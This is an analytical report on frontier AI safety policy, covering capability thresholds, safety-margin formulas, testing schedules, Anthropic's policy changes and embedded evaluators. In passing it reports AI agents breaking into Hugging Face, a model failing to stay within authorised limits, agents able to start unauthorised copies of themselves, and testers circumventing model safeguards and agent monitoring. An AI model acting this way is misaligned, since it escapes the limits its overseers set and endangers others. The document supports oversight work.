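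The forecast proved right less than three months later, in February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. Outsiders could have missed the warning, because Irregular found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about as good at hacking as the older GPT-5, or slightly worse. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved none of Irregular's six hardest challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one. Irregular had little time to experiment with the feature that lets the model keep working after its memory fills up, so its test may have understated the improvement.

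OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in September 2026, about seven months after the first High model. If a company had started building a new filter in February and taken six months, it would have finished just in time for Astra's release. But OpenAI's policy also requires safeguards during a Critical model's development, so the deadline was earlier. OpenAI had evidence in August that Astra might be Critical, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, five months after the first High classification.

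The seven months separate two of OpenAI's decisions, so the figure partly reflects how cautious the company was each time. If OpenAI classified the first model as High before the evidence was conclusive, models may have crossed that threshold later, and the true interval may have been shorter. One interval in one field is also too little evidence to predict how long a company will have between thresholds in biology.

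For everyone else, the time until a similar model is free to download also matters. Kapoor and Narayanan put this lag at only months. If it is six months, then in August 2026, before OpenAI declared Astra Critical, criminals could download a model as capable as OpenAI's first High one. In March 2027, they could download one as capable as Astra. These dates are only a rough guide, because downloadable models may lag more or less in hacking than in general ability.

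The lag also determines whether restricting a closed model gives defenders enough time. If defenders need two months to find the flaws in hospital software and hospitals need four months to install the fixes, a six-month lag would be just enough. With a three-month lag, many hospitals would still be vulnerable when the published model arrived.

### Decisions that warnings changed

Companies have given up sales because of what their tests found. For example, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, which gave some defenders a head start over attackers. It did this even though its policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so a company may act on a warning that its written commitments don't cover.

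OpenAI's handling of Astra is closer to an if-then commitment. The company found that the model had reached the Critical threshold, released it to the public with limits on its cyber features, and gave only a small group full access. Most customers can still use the model, and the limits make it less useful to attackers unless someone finds a way around them.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, reportedly because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release, but the problem was the model's behaviour rather than its crossing a capability threshold. The decision didn't end work on more capable models, since OpenAI had built GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

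Governments can act on a warning too. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the US government was blocking Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Decoder.

Stopping development hurts a company more than limiting a release, because its competitors can overtake it. The main training pauses of summer 2026 followed actual break-ins, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop because of a forecast alone.

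### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic once promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It kept its existing safeguards, but now lists protection against hostile states stealing model weights only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

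Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective-action problem, since the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

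Anthropic had a second reason, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. In the invented company's test, for example, the threshold is ten networks. Suppose a model takes control of ten, but one had a faulty firewall. If a result of ten means halting work for six months, the company has a strong incentive to exclude the faulty network and report nine.

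In any if-then commitment, a stricter consequence makes the company more reluctant to admit that the condition has been met. Dropping the consequence would remove that reluctance, but also much of the benefit of an honest answer. A company could instead keep the consequence and let independent testers decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

The collective-action argument has force, but any leading company could use it to justify continuing. If they all did, none would pause, even if each would prefer that they all pause. Anthropic responds by making some delays depend on its competitors. It promises to delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If all competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments, it also promises to match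 their safeguards, delaying if necessary.

Clear evidence about competitors will often be hard to get. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed almost equally well on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, and companies keep their best unreleased models secret. The promise to delay when in the lead may therefore rarely apply.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an open admission to a promise Anthropic would probably not keep. They still worry that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will copy the weaker commitment, and that Anthropic largely assesses itself.

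### Dispute over a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has already provided a test of the new policy. A model reaches the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. If that happens, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep thorough records of its AI development and systematically check its models' behaviour, but it does not plan an automatic pause.

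In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. It then gave METR 11 weeks to examine the claim (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, on her reading, the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Zvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

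The wording of the threshold leaves room for disagreement. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is slightly below the threshold. But METR compared today's pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated in April 2024, so the pace from 2018 to 2024 was probably slower, and today's pace may be more than double that. Anthropic made its statement in August, and METR's estimate is for October, so both could be correct.

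Outsiders can't settle the question from the published evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic deserves credit for letting investigators in, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on whether a warning has arrived.

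Testing before release didn't settle the question either. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research but did not try to verify compliance with any specific threshold in the company's policies.

### A common measure for a common limit

If companies won't pause alone, they need a way to agree on limits and check that others respect them. Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

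In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing companies' models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's figures even though they might help competitors. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, hoped the field could agree on common limits. Such limits would weaken the collective-action argument, because a company could slow down knowing that its competitors were doing the same.

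Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity covers only the initial training and is hard to compare between companies that process text differently. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, although the time horizon METR measured rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about six hours for GPT-5.2. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress, so companies would also need to limit what they add after the initial training.

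## Safety margins

Even without an agreement between companies, each developer can keep its own models some distance from a dangerous level of capability. The invented company from the first section has a threshold of ten practice networks, and it could keep a margin in three ways:

- It could set an alarm at a lower score, for example by starting to build its filter once a model takes over five networks.
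- It could apply its safeguards whenever it can't rule out danger. If a model takes over seven networks and the testers had no time to let it retry, the company would treat the model as if it had reached ten.
- It could limit how far each new model may exceed the last, for example by using at most four times the effective compute before it tests again.

Setting the alarm below the threshold mainly leaves room for progress between tests. Acting on unclear results helps guard against abilities that the testers failed to elicit. Limiting the step from one model to the next makes it less likely that a single new model will pass both the alarm and the threshold.

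### How large a margin has to be

The size of the margin depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose a model scores just below the alarm, so the company does nothing. T months later, the company tests its newest model, finds that it is above the alarm, and needs another R months to install safeguards. By then, capability has been growing for T + R months. If it doubles every d months, it has grown by a factor of 2^((T + R) / d). The first model may also have been more capable than its score showed, by a factor e that allows for incomplete elicitation. To have the safeguards ready in time, the company has to divide the dangerous level by this number to get its alarm level:

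margin factor = e × 2^((T + R) / d)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. The company tests every six months, needs three months to install safeguards, and sets e at 1.5. The three doubling times below are estimates of METR's trend over different periods. The last two columns add a one-off jump worth seven months of progress, about the lead that Epoch AI estimated for Claude Mythos Preview in hacking.

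| Doubling time | Margin factor | Alarm level | Margin factor with a jump | Alarm level with a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.7 | 10.9 hours | 7.3 | 5.5 hours |
| 4 months | 7.1 | 5.6 hours | 24 | 1.7 hours |
| 89 days | 12.6 | 3.2 hours | 66 | 36 minutes |

Underestimating how fast capability grows can use up the whole margin. If the company assumes a doubling time of seven months, it sets the alarm at 10.9 hours. If capability actually doubles every four months, its newest model could have a horizon of 78 hours by the time the safeguards are ready, nearly twice the dangerous level.

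An alarm set at 3.2 hours would have gone off in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Setting it at 10.9 hours would have delayed it by six months, until Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026.

A company needs a smaller margin if it builds its safeguards before it needs them. If the filter is already finished, R is zero, and the factor at a four-month doubling time falls from 7.1 to 4.2. Pausing training while the company installs the safeguards has much the same effect, because its models stop improving in the meantime, so a promise to pause can partly replace a margin.

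The formula assumes steady growth and a constant elicitation gap, but newer models sometimes gain more from better tools than older ones did. It also assumes that the company can still add safeguards after the next test. A company that has published a model's weights can't do that, so the margin has to cover every improvement that anyone might later make to that model.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

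The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could gain a dangerous ability through post-training techniques costing less than 1% of its total training cost. This threshold provided a margin for abilities that had not yet been drawn out of the model. The margin was fairly generous, since several of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed cost 0.1% of training or less.

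The 2023 policy also called for a sixfold buffer, according to the change log in Anthropic's May 2025 version. If this means six times the effective compute, we can compare it with the company's own rough estimate of progress. Anthropic put the growth in effective compute at about 35 times a year on average between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, and with e again at 1.5, the formula gives:

| Time between tests | Time to install safeguards | Margin factor in effective compute |
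|---|---|---|
| Three months | None, because training pauses | 3.6 |
| Six months | None, because training pauses | 8.9 |
| Six months | Three months, while training continues | 22 |

The top row resembles Anthropic's 2023 policy, which combined tests every three months with a promise to pause training before capabilities outgrew the company's security. Under those conditions, a sixfold buffer was enough and left some room for a jump. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months and removed the sixfold figure. In February 2026 it dropped the general promise to pause. Under the formula, both the longer interval and the end of the promise required a larger margin.

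Anthropic said the science of testing was not mature enough to set the size of a buffer confidently. From October 2024, its policy instead required it to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds, and to forecast informally how much results would improve with further training and better elicitation before the next round of tests. The May 2025 version also left "headroom" in case someone stole a model or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service in the following months, though the company called these effects very difficult to estimate.

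Anthropic was right that a precise number would have suggested more knowledge than it had. But a rough number, even if it is wrong, lets outsiders see when a company has used up its margin. If the company promises only to stay "sufficiently far" from a threshold, its leaders decide after each test how far that is. Anthropic's July 2026 version doesn't set a numerical buffer either. In it, Anthropic asks for strong arguments that a developer has kept the risk low, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument.

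### Choosing a unit

The company in the earlier example could set its alarm at 5.6 hours only because it had defined danger in hours. Real policies rarely allow such a calculation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies. They think capability thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. But eight of the companies scored 10% or less for stating their thresholds in numbers, and most used vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift", so they can't show that a model is a factor of seven below the threshold.

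A safety margin is easy to state when the threshold includes a number. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is achieving a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI could set an alarm at half the 2024 time. Google DeepMind has removed a number from its policy. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantially faster AI research, but the next version referred only to "historical rates".

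Companies could also base safety margins on the probability of harm. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with government guidance, tentatively suggests basing thresholds on the yearly risk a model would pose without safeguards. The ASL-3 threshold would be a hundredth of that for ASL-4, the next level up. If a company applied ASL-4 at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, it would apply ASL-3 at 1 in a million.

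This unit works equally well for biology and hacking, but nobody can convert a test score directly into a probability. The risk to hospitals also depends on how many criminals can use the model, how often they attack, and how well hospitals protect themselves. Two careful analysts might easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the same model, a difference as large as the margin between the two levels.

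A developer that lacks a perfect unit of measurement can still set alarms on several measures, such as the time horizon, the success rate on whole attacks and the success rate on the hardest step, and act when any alarm goes off. A poor choice of unit then does less harm, but the developer will have more false alarms.

The European Union's Code of Practice also does not specify a unit. Companies that follow it include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for incomplete elicitation, improvements after the test, and safeguards that may fail. The first two correspond roughly to e and to growth over time in the formula, and the third is an extra allowance. The Code does not set a size for the margin, so regulators still have to judge whether a particular margin is adequate.

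### Smaller steps between models

In 2023, supporters of frontier AI regulation advised developers to avoid large jumps in capability between the models they train and release. They suggested that standards could define a large jump as a multiple of the computation used for the largest model known to be safe, adjusted for better algorithms.

Suppose the invented company's model takes control of three practice networks, and the number doubles each time the company quadruples its effective compute. If its next model uses four times as much, it takes control of six networks, which sets off the alarm at five but is still below the threshold of ten. If the company goes straight to sixteen times as much, the model takes control of twelve, and the company learns that it needed safeguards only after building a dangerous model.

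Anthropic's May 2025 policy used steps of this size. The company had to run a full set of tests on a new model once it reached four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could choose a smaller step until the stricter safeguards were ready. If a model required ASL-3 security that the company did not yet have, Anthropic promised not to train any other model at least as capable.

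At the average pace Anthropic estimated, a fourfold step takes a little under five months. The rule therefore allowed rapid progress but made a very large untested leap less likely.

The main weakness of such limits is that new training methods can make a model much more capable without making it larger, as reasoning models showed. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, but it had no comparable measure for later improvements and counted those in calendar months instead. A breakthrough in the second month might therefore not trigger new tests until the sixth, unless the officer asked for them sooner.

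A developer can reduce this risk by changing one thing at a time. For example, it can try a new training method on a model no larger than its last one and test the result before scaling up. This would separate the effect of the method from the effect of size. However, it requires extra training runs, and a smaller model may not show an ability that the same method would produce in a larger one.

### Safeguards before the evidence is clear

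A company that can't measure how close a model is to a threshold can still decide what to do when it is unsure. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, or else treat the model as though it had. The company expected that it might be unable to show this for a substantial period.

Anthropic applied this rule the same month when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI has also given models its High rating as a precaution, in biology for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

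Such a rule needs no estimate of how fast capability grows. It also reduces the harm if an outsider later finds a better way to get biological advice out of a model, because the filters are already there. But the rule helps only if the testers realise they are unsure. If they wrongly believe a low score is conclusive, they won't apply the safeguards. Precautions against biological misuse also do little about an unexpected ability in another field.

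Extra precautions can burden both developers and users. ASL-3 includes filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and stronger protection of the weights. Anthropic expected that meeting its security standard would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security and closely related tasks. Filters can also stop legitimate biologists from getting answers. If Claude Opus 4 posed little danger, some of this burden was unnecessary, although Anthropic could use the same protections for later models.

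Whether a false alarm is worth risking depends on how the developer would respond to the alarm. Suppose a filter costs $5 million a month and guards against an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. The filter is worth the cost if it reduces the monthly chance of such an attack by more than 1 in 2,000. If pausing training costs $500 million a month, the pause has to reduce that chance by more than 1 in 20. A developer should therefore be willing to add a filter on much weaker evidence than it would need to pause training.

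This is a reason to set several alarms at different levels. The May 2025 policy listed quick temporary measures, such as blocking answers, using a less capable model for one subject, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. The July 2026 version says it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds for automated research that would trigger less demanding safeguards, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to any.

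### Margins that shrink when they start to cost something

The calculation for the filter counted damage to everyone. A company bears only part of that damage but pays for the filter itself, so it has an incentive to set its alarms too high, or to raise them when a model gets close. Anthropic has narrowed its requirements several times:

- In 2023, a model would have needed ASL-3 safeguards if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint that would lead to more tests and faster preparation.
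- On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard.
- In July 2026, a month before it reported that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold for automated AI research, it specified that they would not cross it if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

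Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It had come to believe the early signs of self-copying did not require ASL-3. It excluded sophisticated insiders because it thought the main danger from biological misuse was that many users would get around the filters, not that a few employees would steal the weights. It reasoned that the trend might continue if other factors kept slowing AI progress as much as AI sped it up. The company has also added requirements. In March 2025, for example, it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

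These arguments are reasonable, and a company that could never correct a badly chosen threshold would waste effort on the wrong dangers. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because the rule was about to become burdensome. The timing of the May 2025 change makes the second explanation hard to dismiss, even though the stated reason is plausible.

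A margin can also shrink without any change to the alarm if a company measures danger relative to its competitors. If the company counts only what its model adds to what criminals can already do with other models, its model appears safer each time a competitor releases a dangerous one, even though hospitals are no better protected. Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out this comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom", but Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had revised its policy so that it could justify releasing a model partly because it added little risk beyond that of competitors' models.

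Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a record of each change and the reasons for it. Anthropic already does this, so outsiders can trace what happened to its buffer. A stronger rule would let a company change its margin only for future models. If the invented company's model takes over six networks, the company might conclude that it should have set the alarm at seven instead of five. Under this rule, it could set the alarm at seven for its next model, but it would still have to build the filter for this one.

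## Testing more often

A developer that tests its models more often can manage with a smaller safety margin, because capability has less time to grow between tests. If capability doubles every four months, testing every three months instead of every six cuts the necessary margin by a factor of about 1.7. The timing of each test matters too. Suppose a company tests its model in January and April, and gives it a better hacking tool in February. Its engineers could be working with a much more dangerous model for two months before anyone tests it.

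### What can trigger a new test

Interim testing is testing between releases: during training, during internal use and after release. A company can follow the calendar, or it can test when something happens, such as the saving of a new checkpoint (a copy of the model from partway through its development). Each trigger suits a different kind of surprise:

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it can miss |
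|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows by a set multiple | A jump from a larger training run | Gains from a new tool or training method |
| A set time passes | Many small improvements that add up | A jump soon after the last test |
| The developer saves a new checkpoint | An ability that appears during training | Improvements made without more training |
| More employees get access | A dangerous ability, before many people can use it | Harm during training or early internal use |
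| The model gets a new tool | An ability the model has only with that tool | Tools that outsiders add after release |
| Someone publishes a better elicitation method | An ability that earlier tests failed to draw out | Methods that attackers keep secret |

A fixed schedule is the only trigger that works even if nobody notices a change. But if a surprise is equally likely at any time, testing every six months leaves it undetected for three months on average. The other triggers can bring the test forward to the day of the change if someone recognises the change and tells the testers. An engineer who writes a small fix that lets the model retry its failed attempts may not think of it as a new tool, and so may not report it.

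A company also controls some of these events. It can test a model before giving more employees access, which is why METR treats widespread internal use as the latest acceptable point for a test. It can't test ahead of a new elicitation method in the same way, because attackers may read about the method on the same day as the testers.

### A more capable model under the same name

AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The later one finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier one, and also solved the second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new model release.

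A policy that required tests only for new releases would have missed this improvement. AISI published the first result in April 2026 and the second in May, so a rule requiring another test three months after the first would not have taken effect until July. A rule based on checkpoints would have caught the improvement. AISI doesn't report how much computation separated the two copies, so it is unclear whether a rule based on effective compute would have worked.

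Ten attempts are too few to measure such an improvement well. Testers need about 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 40 attempts on one network could use four billion tokens for a single checkpoint. A company that tests every checkpoint but makes only a few attempts each time may overlook a doubling of the success rate. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing because no earlier model had succeeded on that network.

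Testing more often also produces more false alarms. Suppose a harmless model has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm by luck in any one test. A company that tests it in three fields every quarter has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Monthly tests raise this to 84%. The company can repeat a test before it acts on the result, but this takes more staff time and, if the alarm was real, leaves the model in use for longer.

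### From fixed intervals to looser ones

The three companies with the best-known policies all began with numbers:

| Company | When the first policy called for tests | What a later version says |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months (2023) | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra updates for some new models (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Every twofold increase in effective compute, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Tests for new frontier models, major internal agents and significant changes in how people can use a model (2025) |
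| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Regular tests of its most powerful models, with no stated interval (2025) |

At the average pace Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, effective compute doubles in a little over two months, quadruples in just under five and grows sixfold in six. OpenAI's first rule was therefore the strictest of the three, and by mentioning breakthroughs it also covered new training methods, which the multiples don't capture. The events in OpenAI's 2025 version are sensible triggers, but an outsider can more easily check whether a company has gone six months without a test than whether it has overlooked a "significant" change.

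Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. This is plausible, given that the most thorough assessments can take several weeks. If a full round takes six weeks, going from four rounds a year to two frees 12 weeks for building harder tests. A rule that counts from the end of one round to the end of the next is also hard to keep when nobody knows how long a round will take.

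The longer interval had a drawback, because even a better test can miss what happens in the fourth month if it is run only every six months. Anthropic could also have tried to relieve a shortage of staff time by hiring more testers, although people who can design such tests may be hard to find. The argument for a longer interval is strongest when the existing tests are poor, since running a poor test twice as often doesn't make it more informative.

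### What a Risk Report covers

Anthropic's current policy sets a schedule for publishing Risk Reports but not for running tests. In each report, the company explains how dangerous it believes its models are and why it considers the risk justified. The report covers models that existed on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. It includes all released models and any internal model that Anthropic has found could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones through misalignment or automated research. At a minimum, these internal models include those that do large-scale research without human involvement.

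Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these two kinds. This improves on rules that ignore a model until its release, but it leaves two gaps. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes the determination, so the deadline doesn't make the company test for these risks any sooner. The rule for internal models also leaves out biological and chemical weapons, so Anthropic would not have to publish anything about an unreleased model with a new ability in biology that thieves would want.

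Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, even a correct report can soon be out of date.

Outside reviews take longer still. The August report covered models as of 15 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared nearly four months later, on 5 November. METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. With a four-month doubling time, capability would almost have doubled before the public learned of METR's doubt. The review was part of a broader investigation with unusually deep access, so a narrower review might have been quicker but might also have found less.

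### Legal duties on timing

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice asks companies to run lighter tests between full assessments. The companies choose the trigger points, which can depend on time, training computation, stage of development or the number of people with access. They also have to update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with exceptions, for example if a model hasn't changed.

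California's SB 53 does not require developers to test models at set intervals. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose, they must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives the state regular information about unreleased models, but a company that rarely assesses them will have little to summarise.

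A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine could discourage developers from making firm promises. A company that goes four months between tests may have broken the law if it promised to test every three months, but probably not if it promised to test "regularly". Legislators could avoid this problem by setting a minimum testing frequency themselves, as the Code does for reports.

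### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. They can't respond to a new checkpoint or tool they don't know about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an assessment designed to follow a calendar schedule instead of model releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a single month. METR found that the companies' agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments of themselves but couldn't make them very hard to stop, and it expected this to change substantially in the coming months. Even so, it planned the next round only tentatively, for late 2026. Any company could have left the exercise without the public finding out.

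In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working alongside the developers could learn of a new training method the week the company adopts it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and the team can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. METR is the only evaluator with this much access.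 SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with such business has a reason not to ask for a test that could delay a profitable release.

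OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to checkpoints from that run.
- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months.
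- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of its stay as six weeks.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

METR could use its access to checkpoints to find when a behaviour first appeared in training. But the assessments focus more on models' behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards than on dangerous capabilities, and at least two of them end within months. Apollo Research and Transluce might therefore miss a model's sudden improvement at hacking in the fifth month.

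Critics also doubt that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and that Apollo Research's staff have to involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but objects that none of them includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Such a check would find missed tests.

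Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an engineer who fears for his job is less likely to tell an evaluator that a new tool has made a model much more capable.

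### What limits the number of tests

Some forms of testing need little labour. According to METR's *Updates*, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and found several new ones. Repeating this every quarter at four companies would take 96 person-weeks a year, or about two full-time jobs. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it is probably limited more by access than by money. Smaller organisations may have more trouble raising money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model.

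Testers can also lose access while they still need it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI found a way around the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said they now worked, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A change in safeguards should therefore also trigger a test, even if the model stays the same.

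Automation makes it easier to repeat such tests. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has built an automated system for finding ways around its filters against biological weapons, meant to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people who look for such weaknesses in return for rewards. The company can run a system like this after every change to its filters, which would be hard to do with hundreds of people.

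Testing more often doesn't help if the tests have become too easy. In its assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR found that the company's models had already reached the top of most of its tests of autonomy. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic needed harder tests, which can take months to build. AISI, for example, took five months to build its Zero Energy network.

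### Light tests between thorough ones

A company can save time for that work by combining two kinds of test. Suppose a thorough round takes 30 working days and a light, automated test takes three. Two thorough rounds and ten light tests a year take 90 days, compared with 120 for four thorough rounds, and the company never goes much longer than a month without testing. It can also run a light test whenever it saves an important checkpoint or adds a tool, and start a thorough round early if the score rises by more than chance would explain.

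A light test has to include tasks that the current model usually fails, or its score will have no room to rise. It should also score the hardest steps of an attack separately and occasionally use a higher token limit.

The main risk is that a company treats a good score on a light test as proof that nothing has changed. A light test for hacking will never reveal a new ability in biology, and repeating it doesn't make its tasks more realistic. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the test's specific settings. The thorough rounds therefore have to include an open-ended search for abilities that nobody has listed. Most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. For many of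 them, starting such a search would probably be more useful than repeating their existing tests twice as often.

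## Research on predicting capabilities

Even frequent testing covers only models that already exist. A company whose filter takes half a year to build would like to know what a model will be able to do before training it. Researchers have tried several ways to predict this.

### What a useful forecast contains

Suppose the invented company announces on 1 March that its models will soon be much better at hacking. Its engineers can't tell from this when to start building the filter, and nobody can later show that the announcement was wrong. A useful forecast specifies the dangerous capability, such as taking over ten practice networks without help, and gives a range for the date or amount of training computation at which it will appear. For example, the company might put a 90% chance on the first such model arriving between September and the following March. The company must also record the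 forecast before it sees the result, so that it can't adjust the forecast to fit.

Anyone relying on a forecasting method also needs to know how often it raises false alarms. Suppose one new model in ten crosses a capability threshold, and the method flags all of these but also flags 20% of the others. Out of 100 models, it gives 10 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms are real. METR specified the dangers and the date in advance in its six-month projection for OpenAI's models, but one projection can't establish a false-alarm rate.

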